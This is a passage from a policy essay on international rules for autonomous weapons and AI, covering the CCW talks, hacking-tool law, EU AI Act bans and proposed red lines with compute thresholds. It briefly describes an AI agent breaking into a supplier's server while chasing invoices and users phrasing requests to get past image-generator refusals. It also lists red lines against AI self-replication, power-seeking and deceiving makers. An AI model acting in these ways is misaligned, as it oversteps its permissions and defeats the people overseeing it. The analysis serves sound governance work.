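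The deletion therefore weakened control over software less than the regrets suggest. It weakened control over finished weapons more, since governments and companies sell these abroad. Armenia had wanted the report to address irresponsible transfers, and India had wanted it to address diversion, where weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer.

### Whether existing law is enough

The states that resist new rules make different arguments. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but would let each state decide how.

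This position has considerable merit. A commander who sends a munition at a market is already a war criminal, whatever software the munition runs. Russia also fought to keep the December text's clause that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used", and its whole argument depends on that principle. The United States objected that some rules do depend on technology, including the CCW's own rules on mines and incendiary weapons. That is correct, but it somewhat helps the case for new rules, because governments wrote the CCW rules when they decided that general law was not enough for a particular weapon.

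Existing law requires commanders to take precautions in an attack, but does not specify how long they may leave a machine to choose targets before those precautions become worthless. One army could allow ten minutes and another ten days, and both could claim to comply.

The United States welcomed the September report, including its paragraphs on control and human judgement, and asked for several years of further technical work and voluntary exchanges about national practice. At the November conference it preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Türkiye went further in a statement it put on the United Nations record on 4 September, saying that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. It added that the report does not require states to share source code or training data. That position would limit what a foreign investigator could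 examine.

On the other side, the ICRC (2026) proposed in August to add two rules to the draft. One would ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", and the other would restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank or an air-defence radar is military by nature, while a school becomes a military objective only if, say, an army puts its headquarters there. Under these rules the Harpy could still attack radars, even if the crew died. The militia's drone, which dives into the nearest lorry, would be unlawful because most lorries are civilian.

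The ICRC's rules suit software better than the general prohibitions do. A tester could show the system pictures of people, tanks and buses and see which it attacks, without judging a whole battlefield. The word "used" would also cover a drone built to attack vehicles that a soldier later reprogrammed to attack people. But a state with a long border might think the ban on attacking people would take away its best defence against infantry. The rules would also allow an autonomous attack on a tank whose crew was trying to surrender. Humanitarian law would still forbid that attack, but the system would have to detect the surrender to avoid it.

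Many states want binding rules of some kind. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Chair's text. By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026). Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle none of the questions the last one had left open. Panama doubted that the talks would be worth their cost without a mandate to negotiate, and proposed cutting them to five days if the mandate stayed the same.

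Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join. The history of landmines only partly supports that warning. The United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty but still limited its own use of mines for years, although it remained free to lift those limits.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

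The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 parties gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

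Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The number made no difference because the CCW decides by consensus. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and JURIST and CNA report that the United States did too.

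The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Thöni is partly right, since the group was previously asked only for "elements" of an instrument and is now asked for the instrument itself. But any party can still refuse a binding instrument in 2028.

### Can anyone define human control?

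A rule that requires human control is clear only if governments agree on what "human control" means. In September 2025 they were still arguing about the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and they have since reworded or interpreted it in different ways. The ICRC and campaigners say "meaningful human control". Italy described the control in the final report as "exercised directly or indirectly". Türkiye recorded that the words do not require constant direct control at every phase. The draft of 3 September added "as feasible" to the paragraph on human judgement, and Sri Lanka objected that this turned a legal duty into an operational preference that an army could set aside in the most intense fighting.

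One way to test the phrase is to compare two attacks. In the first, an officer spends fifteen seconds approving each of forty targets suggested by a program. In the second, a naval commander launches a munition that will search for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea where she knows only enemy warships are sailing. If human control means a person's consent before each strike, only the first attack qualifies, because no one approved the individual targets in the second.

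Control over a weapon's effects is closer to what the law needs than a click before each strike. The commander can foresee nearly everything her munition might do, while the officer who clicks before each strike has no idea whether the fortieth target is a barracks or a bakery. The measures on duration, area and number of engagements describe control over effects.

No single limit would work, because twenty minutes is short over the sea but far too long over a town. The drafters therefore wrote "context-appropriate", but that term lets each army set its own limits, so only an extreme case would clearly be a breach. Governments that wanted a minimum pressure for anti-vehicle mines had an easier task, because a person's weight does not change from place to place.

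Some of the measures can be checked with a yes or no, such as whether somebody set a time limit and whether the system can alter its own boundary. A treaty could require these as a minimum and let armies choose the figures, provided that they record them before the attack. It could then define human control as a list of things that a person must have fixed in advance. The list would not guarantee good judgement, but it would give an investigator something to look for. Stop Killer Robots wanted measures like these to be obligations and feared that the September draft made them optional.

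### Conduct rules for AI models

For general AI models, a rule against specific conduct avoids the main fault of a capability test, because a ban on breaking into hospital networks doesn't prevent anyone from using the same model to repair payroll software. The EU already takes this approach in prohibiting a list of AI practices.

In its simplest version, however, the rule is broken only once the hospital's computers stop working. Drafters can make the breach occur earlier, as the second prohibition of December 2025 did. A commander broke that rule by launching a munition whose effects she could not foresee, even if it hit nothing, just as reckless driving can be an offence even when nobody is hit. An AI treaty could likewise forbid releasing an agent onto other people's networks without being able to anticipate and limit what it will do.

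"Anticipate" would be the difficult word, because even developers struggle to predict what their models can do. A strict reading would forbid the release of almost any capable agent, and a lenient one would excuse a company that had not tried to find out. "Limit" is more promising, because a company can give an agent access only to named systems for a fixed number of hours and prevent it from widening its own permissions. Such limits would have stopped the agent that broke into a supplier's server while chasing late invoices, whatever skills it had. The measures for LAWS carry over quite directly here, but only where somebody other than the attacker runs the agent, since a criminal with a private copy of the weights will not set the limits.

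Conduct rules also need a person to hold responsible. In a March speech, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. Armies at least start with a structure for accountability, because soldiers are identifiable, have commanders and can be court-martialled. But the user of an AI model may be anonymous, in another country and unknown to the state that signed the treaty.

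The December text included the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the agent for the break-in at the supplier, but the treaty would still have to say whether the employee who asked about the invoices, the company that connected the agent to the internet, or the developer is responsible. The company is the best choice in most cases, since it decided what the agent could reach. For private users, the treaty would have to oblige each state to pass and enforce its own criminal law, as the December text did by requiring states to prevent and suppress violations by persons under their jurisdiction.

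The draft treaty on superintelligence also forbids attempts, because even good enforcement comes too late if the first forbidden use does irreversible harm.

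## Laws that already ban some software

A law against hacking applies only once somebody hacks or tries to. Legislators who wanted to act sooner have restricted hacking tools, so prosecutors and export officials already work with legal definitions of dangerous programs.

### Hacking tools in the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Articles 2 to 5 require parties to make it a crime in their own law to break into computer systems, intercept private data, damage data or seriously hinder a system. Article 6 covers the tools for these offences. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), demand for hacking tools can create a black market, so criminal law should prohibit dangerous acts "at the source". A 1929 convention had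 already taken a similar approach to counterfeit money.

Under Article 6, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant produced, sold, imported, distributed or otherwise made available the program, or obtained it for use. The prosecutor must also prove that the program was "designed or adapted primarily" for one of the four offences. The defendant must have acted intentionally and "without right", meaning without permission or another legal justification, and must have specifically intended that somebody use the program for an offence.

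Possession with the same intent is also an offence, though a state may require that the person held several items, because the number helps to prove intent. As with chemicals, the number of stolen passwords is useful evidence, because nobody has a legitimate need for 5,000 of them, but the number of copies of a program is not.

The drafters debated at length how to treat dual-use tools. They rejected covering only programs designed exclusively or specifically for crime, fearing "insurmountable difficulties of proof", presumably because a defendant could nearly always name some harmless use. They also rejected covering every program and letting guilt depend entirely on the defendant's intent, which would have been close to the general purpose criterion for chemicals, but without its check on types and quantities. They settled on programs that are "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily"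 for an offence, and expected this wording alone to exclude most dual-use tools.

Suppose one program tries stolen passwords on thousands of bank accounts, and another lists every machine connected to a network. Engineers use the second to find forgotten equipment, and hackers use it to look for a way in. Selling the password program on a criminal forum is an offence under Article 6, but selling the network scanner is not, even if some buyers are criminals. A hacker who downloads the scanner does not breach Article 6 either, but she commits the Article 2 offence when she uses it to break in. The word "primarily", which Austria struck out of the Mine Ban Treaty, therefore weakens the law less here.

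Paragraph 2 exempts tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The Council of Europe thought the words "without right" already implied this, and gave the example of "cracking-devices" that companies build to test their own products. The exemption depends on permission, so a researcher who probes a hospital's network unasked cannot rely on it, even if she means to report what she finds. This changes if her country punishes break-ins only when the motive is dishonest, as the convention allows.

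Article 6 also lets parties opt out of banning programs. A party that enters a reservation has to punish only the sale, distribution or making available of passwords and similar access data.

### The UN convention and its proposed protocol

Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), copies most of this. It keeps "designed or adapted primarily", the specific intent requirement, the exclusion of authorised testing and the right to opt out. It adds "obtaining" to the list of acts and covers access credentials and electronic signatures as well as passwords.

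The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, but it is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed it and three have ratified it, out of the forty it needs. The United States has not signed. In July the UN's official record of the treaty, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, listed the three as Azerbaijan, Qatar and Viet Nam. Azerbaijan has used the right to opt out. Except for trade in passwords and the like, it will treat minor breaches of Article 11 as lesser violations and impose criminal liability only if they cause serious harm. This defeats much of the purpose of the offence, which is meant to stop people before they do harm.

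Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and some want it to mention AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. China also wants to hold providers of technical support liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. Russia proposes an offence of criminal use of AI, extremism offences, and a catch-all offence for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems.

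Other governments want evidence of a gap before adding offences. Britain would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international frameworks already cover the matter. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. Anjum and Abdalla are right that the existing convention applies regardless of the technology used, so a break-in is illegal access whether a person or an AI agent types the commands. The Chinese offence has more to do with controlling speech than with hacking.

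The tool offence also covers some AI already. The word "adapted" should cover a model fine-tuned mainly for breaking into computers. It should also cover scaffolding, such as a script that directs an ordinary model to attack one network after another, because the script is a program with no other main use. The general model inside the scaffolding stays lawful, even though it may provide nearly all the hacking ability.

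### Export controls on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each member controls the export of those goods under its own law. In 2013, according to The Hill, its 41 members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists. Just Security explains that they had in mind products like FinFisher, a spyware package for governments. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) accepted the aim of protecting dissidents from surveillance but argued that the definition would harm the people who defend computers.

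Software had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. It had to be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to extract or alter data, or change "the standard execution path of a program" so that outsiders could make it run their own instructions.

The arrangement controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as "technology", meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software. It did not control intrusion software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious programs while governments licensed the trade in the systems that launch them.

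Bratus and colleagues objected that changing a program's execution path is an everyday technique in software. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts running programs so that engineers can monitor, debug or repair them. They thought it "squarely" fitted the definition. They also cited BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, which installed itself by modifying the operating system.

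That seems overstated, because the definition also requires a design meant to evade monitoring or defeat protections, and Detours has no obvious design of that kind. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that the security companies Symantec and FireEye also said the definition covered legitimate products that hook into a system and modify its code. They had a better case, because some of those products do have to hide from malicious programs that try to switch them off.

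The control on technical information was the worst part. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes a short program that proves it. The program is intrusion software because it defeats the router's protections and runs her instructions. The arrangement did not control the program itself, so she could send it. But an explanation of how to write it is technology for developing intrusion software, and she might have needed an export licence to email the explanation to the only company able to repair the router.

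In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the 2013 controls into American law. Industry and campaigners sent what the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* calls "a deluge of public comments", many warning that the rule would discourage well-meaning research into vulnerabilities. The department withdrew the proposal.

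The American government then went back to the other members with outside experts. In December 2017 the group agreed that two of its controls on technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). Vulnerability disclosure means telling the people responsible for fixing a flaw about it, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging the information people need to deal with an attack. The researcher in Boston could now send her email without a licence. CyberScoop reported that officials, industry and researchers broadly welcomed the change.

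The exemptions cover information, but not the controlled software and equipment. A program for commanding intrusion software can still be on the list even if a company sells it for authorised tests. The American rules deal with such sales through a licence exception, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). Exporters can send the tools without a licence to banks, insurers and hospitals in most countries, but generally not to government customers in listed countries. The exception does not apply if the exporter "knows or has reason to know" that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

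By 2022, the description of the software had changed little. Controls on tools that "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software had become controls on "command and control", which is somewhat narrower. Most of the improvement came from rules about what people were doing, who was buying and what the seller knew, which suggests that better technical wording would not have been enough. Bratus and colleagues had proposed replacing the definition with one for "exfiltration software", which sends out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or of the computer's user or administrator. That would have matched the worry about surveillance more closely, although it too depends on something nobody can tell from the code, whether someone gave permission.

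Two features of the American rules matter for AI. The rules don't cover published software, so a firm may need a licence to sell an attack tool to one foreign customer but not to post it online for everyone. An AI agreement with the same gap would exempt openly released model weights. The words "specially designed" also leave out general models, though some, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can now write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Defenders can use exploits too, and Bratus and colleagues called generating them automatically the most promising way to decide which flaws to repair first.

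### A banned practice in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a list of practices, most of which concern people's rights more than their safety. One ban covers manipulative AI systems with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, the regulator doesn't have to prove what the company intended, and a company could breach the ban by accident.

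In July 2026 the EU added two practices to those it bans, and was more careful about accidents. The new bans cover systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led the work, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act*. The law does ban those apps, but it also has to deal with general image generators, which can draw almost anything.

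The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) first defines its ban on sexual images without consent by the output. The image must be realistic, not a cartoon, and must show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The regulation then sets different rules for the company that supplies the system and the person who uses it.

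A supplier breaches the ban by putting a system on the market if the system's intended purpose is to make such images. Putting a system on the market also breaches the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

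An app that advertises itself as undressing people in photographs is banned unless it makes sure they consent. A general image generator that refuses such requests is lawful, even though its weights still contain the ability to fulfil them. If users discover that a slightly odd phrasing gets past the refusal, and the supplier does nothing after hearing of it, the supplier is probably in breach. A designer who uses the same system to draw kitchens is not in breach, and neither is someone who gets a forbidden image by accident.

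According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images the ban targets or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. In effect, a capability becomes unlawful when a company releases it without adequate safeguards. This rule does not quite fit any of the five kinds of test, but it is closest to a capability test with a duty of care attached.

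The phrase "significant technical modification" is hard to apply to open models. If brief fine-tuning to remove refusals counts as significant, a developer can comply by training refusals into the weights it publishes. If it doesn't, hardly any capable open image model could comply. The preamble says only that the measures a supplier takes after misuse should be reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source.

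The preamble explicitly exempts "red-teaming" from the ban on child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The preamble gives no such exemption for images of adults, perhaps because testers can use pictures of colleagues who have agreed.

The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026), so regulators have barely begun to work out what "reasonable and adequate" requires. The older bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission issued guidelines on them that month. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that those guidelines do not cover the newly banned practices.

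### Intent, defenders and proof

| | Cybercrime conventions | Wassenaar controls in US rules | New EU ban on sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | made or adapted primarily for hacking | specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software | meant for such images, or able to make them and poorly protected |
| State of mind | intent that somebody commit an offence | none for the basic control; knowledge of misuse cancels the licence exception | supplier: a purpose or a foreseeable outcome; user: a purpose |
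| Defenders | authorised testing and protection | vulnerability disclosure and incident response, for information | consent; explicit red-teaming exemption only for the child-abuse ban |
| What an official must show | the act, the design, the intent and the lack of right | the type of item, the destination and the missing licence | the likely output and the weak safeguards |

Export officials applying the Wassenaar Arrangement have the easiest case to prove, because a customs record and a technical description may be enough. Wassenaar's definition also did the most harm to defenders. A prosecutor under the Budapest Convention has the hardest case, which the convention's drafters accepted to avoid "overcriminalisation". The EU's rule falls in between, because a regulator can prompt a public image generator and record the output without any evidence of what the company was thinking.

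Hacking would be harder to test that way. An image alone usually shows whether it is forbidden, except when that depends on consent, but the code that breaks into a hospital's network looks the same whether the hospital or a criminal ordered it. A safeguard for a hacking model would therefore have to check the user's authority as well as the output. Similarly, the EU says that apps intended for sexual images should have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured. An AI company could ask for proof that a network's owner has agreed to a test, and Anthropic's programme for verified defenders is a step towards that.

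### What carries over to agreements between states

The cybercrime conventions require states to prosecute people but hardly restrict what states themselves do. The Budapest Convention does not affect conduct under lawful government authority, including acts to protect national security. The American export rules exempt shipments made for US government agencies, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. A government could comply with all these laws and still run a large programme to build AI that attacks foreign networks. Drafters who borrowed the definitions for an arms control treaty would have to remove these exemptions, which are probably part of the reason governments accepted the definitions.

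Intent would also be harder to prove against a state. The Budapest Convention gives its parties' police powers to find evidence of intent, such as search and seizure, orders to produce data, and the collection of communications as they happen. People who sell hacking tools leave that evidence in advertisements, price lists and messages to customers. But no court can order a foreign defence ministry to hand over its messages. The convention's parties promise to help each other, including by extradition, but that works only when the government holding the evidence wants the case to succeed.

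National officials can also fix a bad definition fairly quickly. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after the complaints, and BIS later answered 34 questions about the final version, including whether a tester may take her software abroad on a laptop. By contrast, Wassenaar members needed four years to agree on two exemptions. Treaty parties that cannot amend a definition quickly have more reason to keep it narrow from the start, or to give some body the power to interpret it.

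The idea of acting "without right" transfers best. Permission separates a security tester from a criminal, and the network's owner can say whether it gave permission. The GGE's exclusion for chosen targets would treat the two alike. An investigator would not need to know the attacker's intent or which model they used. The rule would also fit state hacking, provided that a government could not authorise its own attack on somebody else's hospital.

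A treaty could adopt the EU's duty to add safeguards by having each state promise to impose it on companies. The duty already reaches some companies abroad, because the Act applies to any supplier that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the supplier is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Other governments could check compliance by opening an account and testing the product. But the duty begins when a company puts a system on the market or into service, so it would miss a model that a laboratory had trained but not yet released.

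## Proposed AI prohibitions and the use of thresholds

The EU's requirement to add safeguards begins when a company puts a system on the market, which is too late if training the system is itself dangerous. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and most recently a prime minister have proposed international rules that would apply earlier. Some would prohibit certain kinds of AI behaviour. Others would ban building superintelligence, roughly AI that far outperforms people. None of these proposals has become a treaty.

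### Red lines for uses and for behaviours

In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during a session of the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, have signed it, urging governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Governments are about to miss that date. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still appealing to other countries to come together, and he hoped for an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

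The call's organisers do not endorse a particular list of red lines, but they give examples, divided into uses and behaviours. One of the uses is giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A ban on that is a conduct rule, and probably the easiest of the proposals to write, because a rule that a human must make the launch decision does not need to define AI. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on this principle in 2024.

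The organisers use "behaviours" to mean what AI systems can do, so most of these examples are capability tests, usually combined with an act such as releasing the system. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", including agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether an agent meets that description depends partly on the defenders. Releasing the same agent could be lawful while hospitals repair their software within a day, and unlawful once they fall behind. An inspector would therefore have to measure both how fast the agent exploits flaws and how fast defenders repair them.

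The World Economic Forum recommends that a red line forbid behaviour that is "well-defined and measurable" (World Economic Forum (2025)). The best-known list of forbidden behaviours only partly meets that standard. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of leading AI scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, lists five things an AI system should not do: replicate or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive its makers or regulators.

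On replication, the scientists wrote that no AI system "should be able to" copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Copying a file takes no skill, so even a simple agent that tidies up a company's servers can copy its own model weights if it has access to them. Compliance therefore depends more on the permissions a company grants than on the model's ability, which makes inspection easier because an inspector can read a list of permissions. Self-improvement is different because it does take skill. The statement also covers building new AI systems of similar ability.

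The red line on power is a rule for the AI system itself, which should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence". A treaty binds states, so drafters would have to turn this into a duty on the company that runs the system and define "unduly". The red line on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase" someone's ability to design such weapons, so a tester has to know what that person could have done without the system, using a library and a search engine.

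The scientists also wanted no AI system to be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial loss. Claude Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks in AISI's trials, and the same skill can be used to repair code. It is unclear whether a model trained to refuse such attacks is still "able" to carry them out. It probably is, at least when outsiders have the weights and can train the refusal away.

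IDAIS would require developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated that they must demonstrate this to their national authorities. A waterworks can meet the similar burden in the Chemical Weapons Convention with its consumption figures. An AI developer would have to prove that its model *cannot* do something, which tests can rarely show. A strict authority could therefore refuse every capable model, while a lenient one would have to accept weak evidence.

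### What counts as superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence looks simpler, since it names one thing. But the proposals describe that thing in quite different ways.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft by Miotti and Wasil, targeted AI that outperforms human reasoning. It treated "artificial general intelligence", "human-level machine intelligence" and "superintelligence" as near-synonyms. That would cause trouble in a treaty, because banning systems as good as an average office worker is very different from banning systems better than every living scientist.

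In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Tens of thousands of people have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, they want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This capability test sets a very high bar. A system could outdo every mathematician, programmer and general and still fall outside the ban because it is bad at some tasks that people find easy, and a developer could leave those weaknesses in place to avoid the ban. The statement is a public appeal and does not need the precision of a legal text, but a treaty could not simply copy the phrase.

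*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Article II defines a superintelligence as a system whose abilities are so far beyond human ones that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This solves the problem of systems with uneven abilities, since an AI that could design a plague but lacked some ordinary human skills would still qualify. But nobody can test whether a system meets the definition, because the only conclusive positive result would be the destruction of humanity.

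The drafters clearly knew this, because they added a presumption. If anyone trains an AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission, the parties "shall" assume that the aim was to create superintelligence. The amount of computing thus serves as evidence of a purpose that inspectors cannot see, as 1,500 tonnes of chlorine at a waterworks does under the general purpose criterion for chemicals.

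Peter Barnett, who helped write that draft, has since proposed a wider category. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop such a system, or if somebody could modify it to do either. The GGE's wording on LAWS left open whether a weapon "is capable" of what a software update would add, whereas Barnett's definition for AI counts capabilities that modification could add. This is cautious, but the category is very hard to limit, since few people would say with certainty what another year of training could not add to a strong model.

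American usage has made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 an executive order told US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for AI in general, without changing AI's legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). An American delegate who speaks of rules for "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean all AI, including spam filters, and not just the systems that MIRI fears. Any treaty that used the word would need to define it, and negotiators would have to check that they all meant the same thing.

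Burnham avoids the problem by not using the word. His planned "Manchester Compact" has four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. None is yet a prohibition, though AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham is particularly worried about "Recursive Self Improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI without human control.

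A definition based on how a laboratory works may be more usable than one based on superintelligence, because an investigator could ask which decisions still need a person's approval without judging how capable the system is. But the core principle, that humans "must always retain control", raises the same question of human control that delegates in Geneva have not settled.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | How it describes superintelligence | Kind of test |
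|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | five behaviours | only as AI that "surpasses human intelligence", in the introduction | mostly capability |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | uses and behaviours still to be negotiated | only as AI that could "far surpass human capabilities", in the introduction | conduct and capability |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | developing superintelligence, until two conditions are met | outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | capability |
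| MIRI draft, 2025 | developing superintelligence, and training above a limit | could destroy humanity | capability, applied through a threshold |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | nothing specific yet | no mention | none yet |

Other initiatives of 2026 are less specific. Global Partners Digital announced in *Drawing the Line* (2026) that it would ask the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, for bans on systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Finland and Norway lead a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 20 other countries have signed the plan and the EU backs it, while the US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

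### Why drafters count operations

The MIRI researchers would have preferred to limit AI by what it can do. In their commentary they explain that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and that computing power is "an available proxy". It is available because it depends on physical equipment. Training a leading model requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a small number of factories make nearly all of them. The largest known data centre holds the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026). A data centre of that size draws about as much electricity as a million American homes.

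The limits are counted in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. Sixteen of them, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to do 10^22 operations and about two years to do 10^24. The chip limit therefore makes it slow to break the training limit in secret.

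However, counting chips is much easier than counting operations. The largest data centre could do 10^25 operations in less than four hours at half its nominal speed. An inspector can see from outside that the building exists, but she would need some way to monitor the chips to find out whether they were used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

A limit on operations also has to define "operation", because chips can do more operations in the same time when they use less precise numbers. The draft requires developers to convert everything to one standard precision or count the raw total, whichever is higher, so that nobody can get under the limit by changing the precision. Drafters also have to decide whether to add together the operations from successive runs on one model, as the EU's law does.

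All these limits apply to training, not use. Barnett focuses on training because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a government trying to contain it has to watch every small cluster in the country, so preventing the training is far easier.

### The limits in law and in the draft

| Text | Operations | What follows above the limit |
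|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | the state's rules for the most advanced models apply |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | the law presumes "high impact capabilities" and adds duties |
| MIRI draft, new models | 10^24 | prohibited |
| MIRI draft, further training of older models | 10^23 | prohibited |
| MIRI draft, monitored training | 10^22 | inspectors must approve and may monitor |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists the figures for California, the EU and the draft. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26, as a reporting threshold, until the government revoked it.

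Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, so the regulator doesn't have to prove capability each time. The European Commission can also decide to include a model that falls below this threshold.

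Under the MIRI draft, training a model with more than 10^24 operations is itself a breach. When the researchers wrote it, between 50 and 100 models had passed this limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at about 3 × 10^24. Those models could stay in use, since nobody can recall them, but a limit of 10^23 on further training would stop people from improving them much. The researchers cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on tonnage forced governments to scrap warships they already had.

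### How a limit decays

A limit on computing operations weakens each year, unlike a limit on tonnes of a chemical, because better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, an ability that needs *L* operations today will need *L* / *r*^*t* after *t* years. For example, if a treaty sets the limit at 10^25 operations and the requirement falls threefold each year, an ability that needs 10^25 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A developer could then reach the prohibited ability with about a ninth of the operations the treaty allows.

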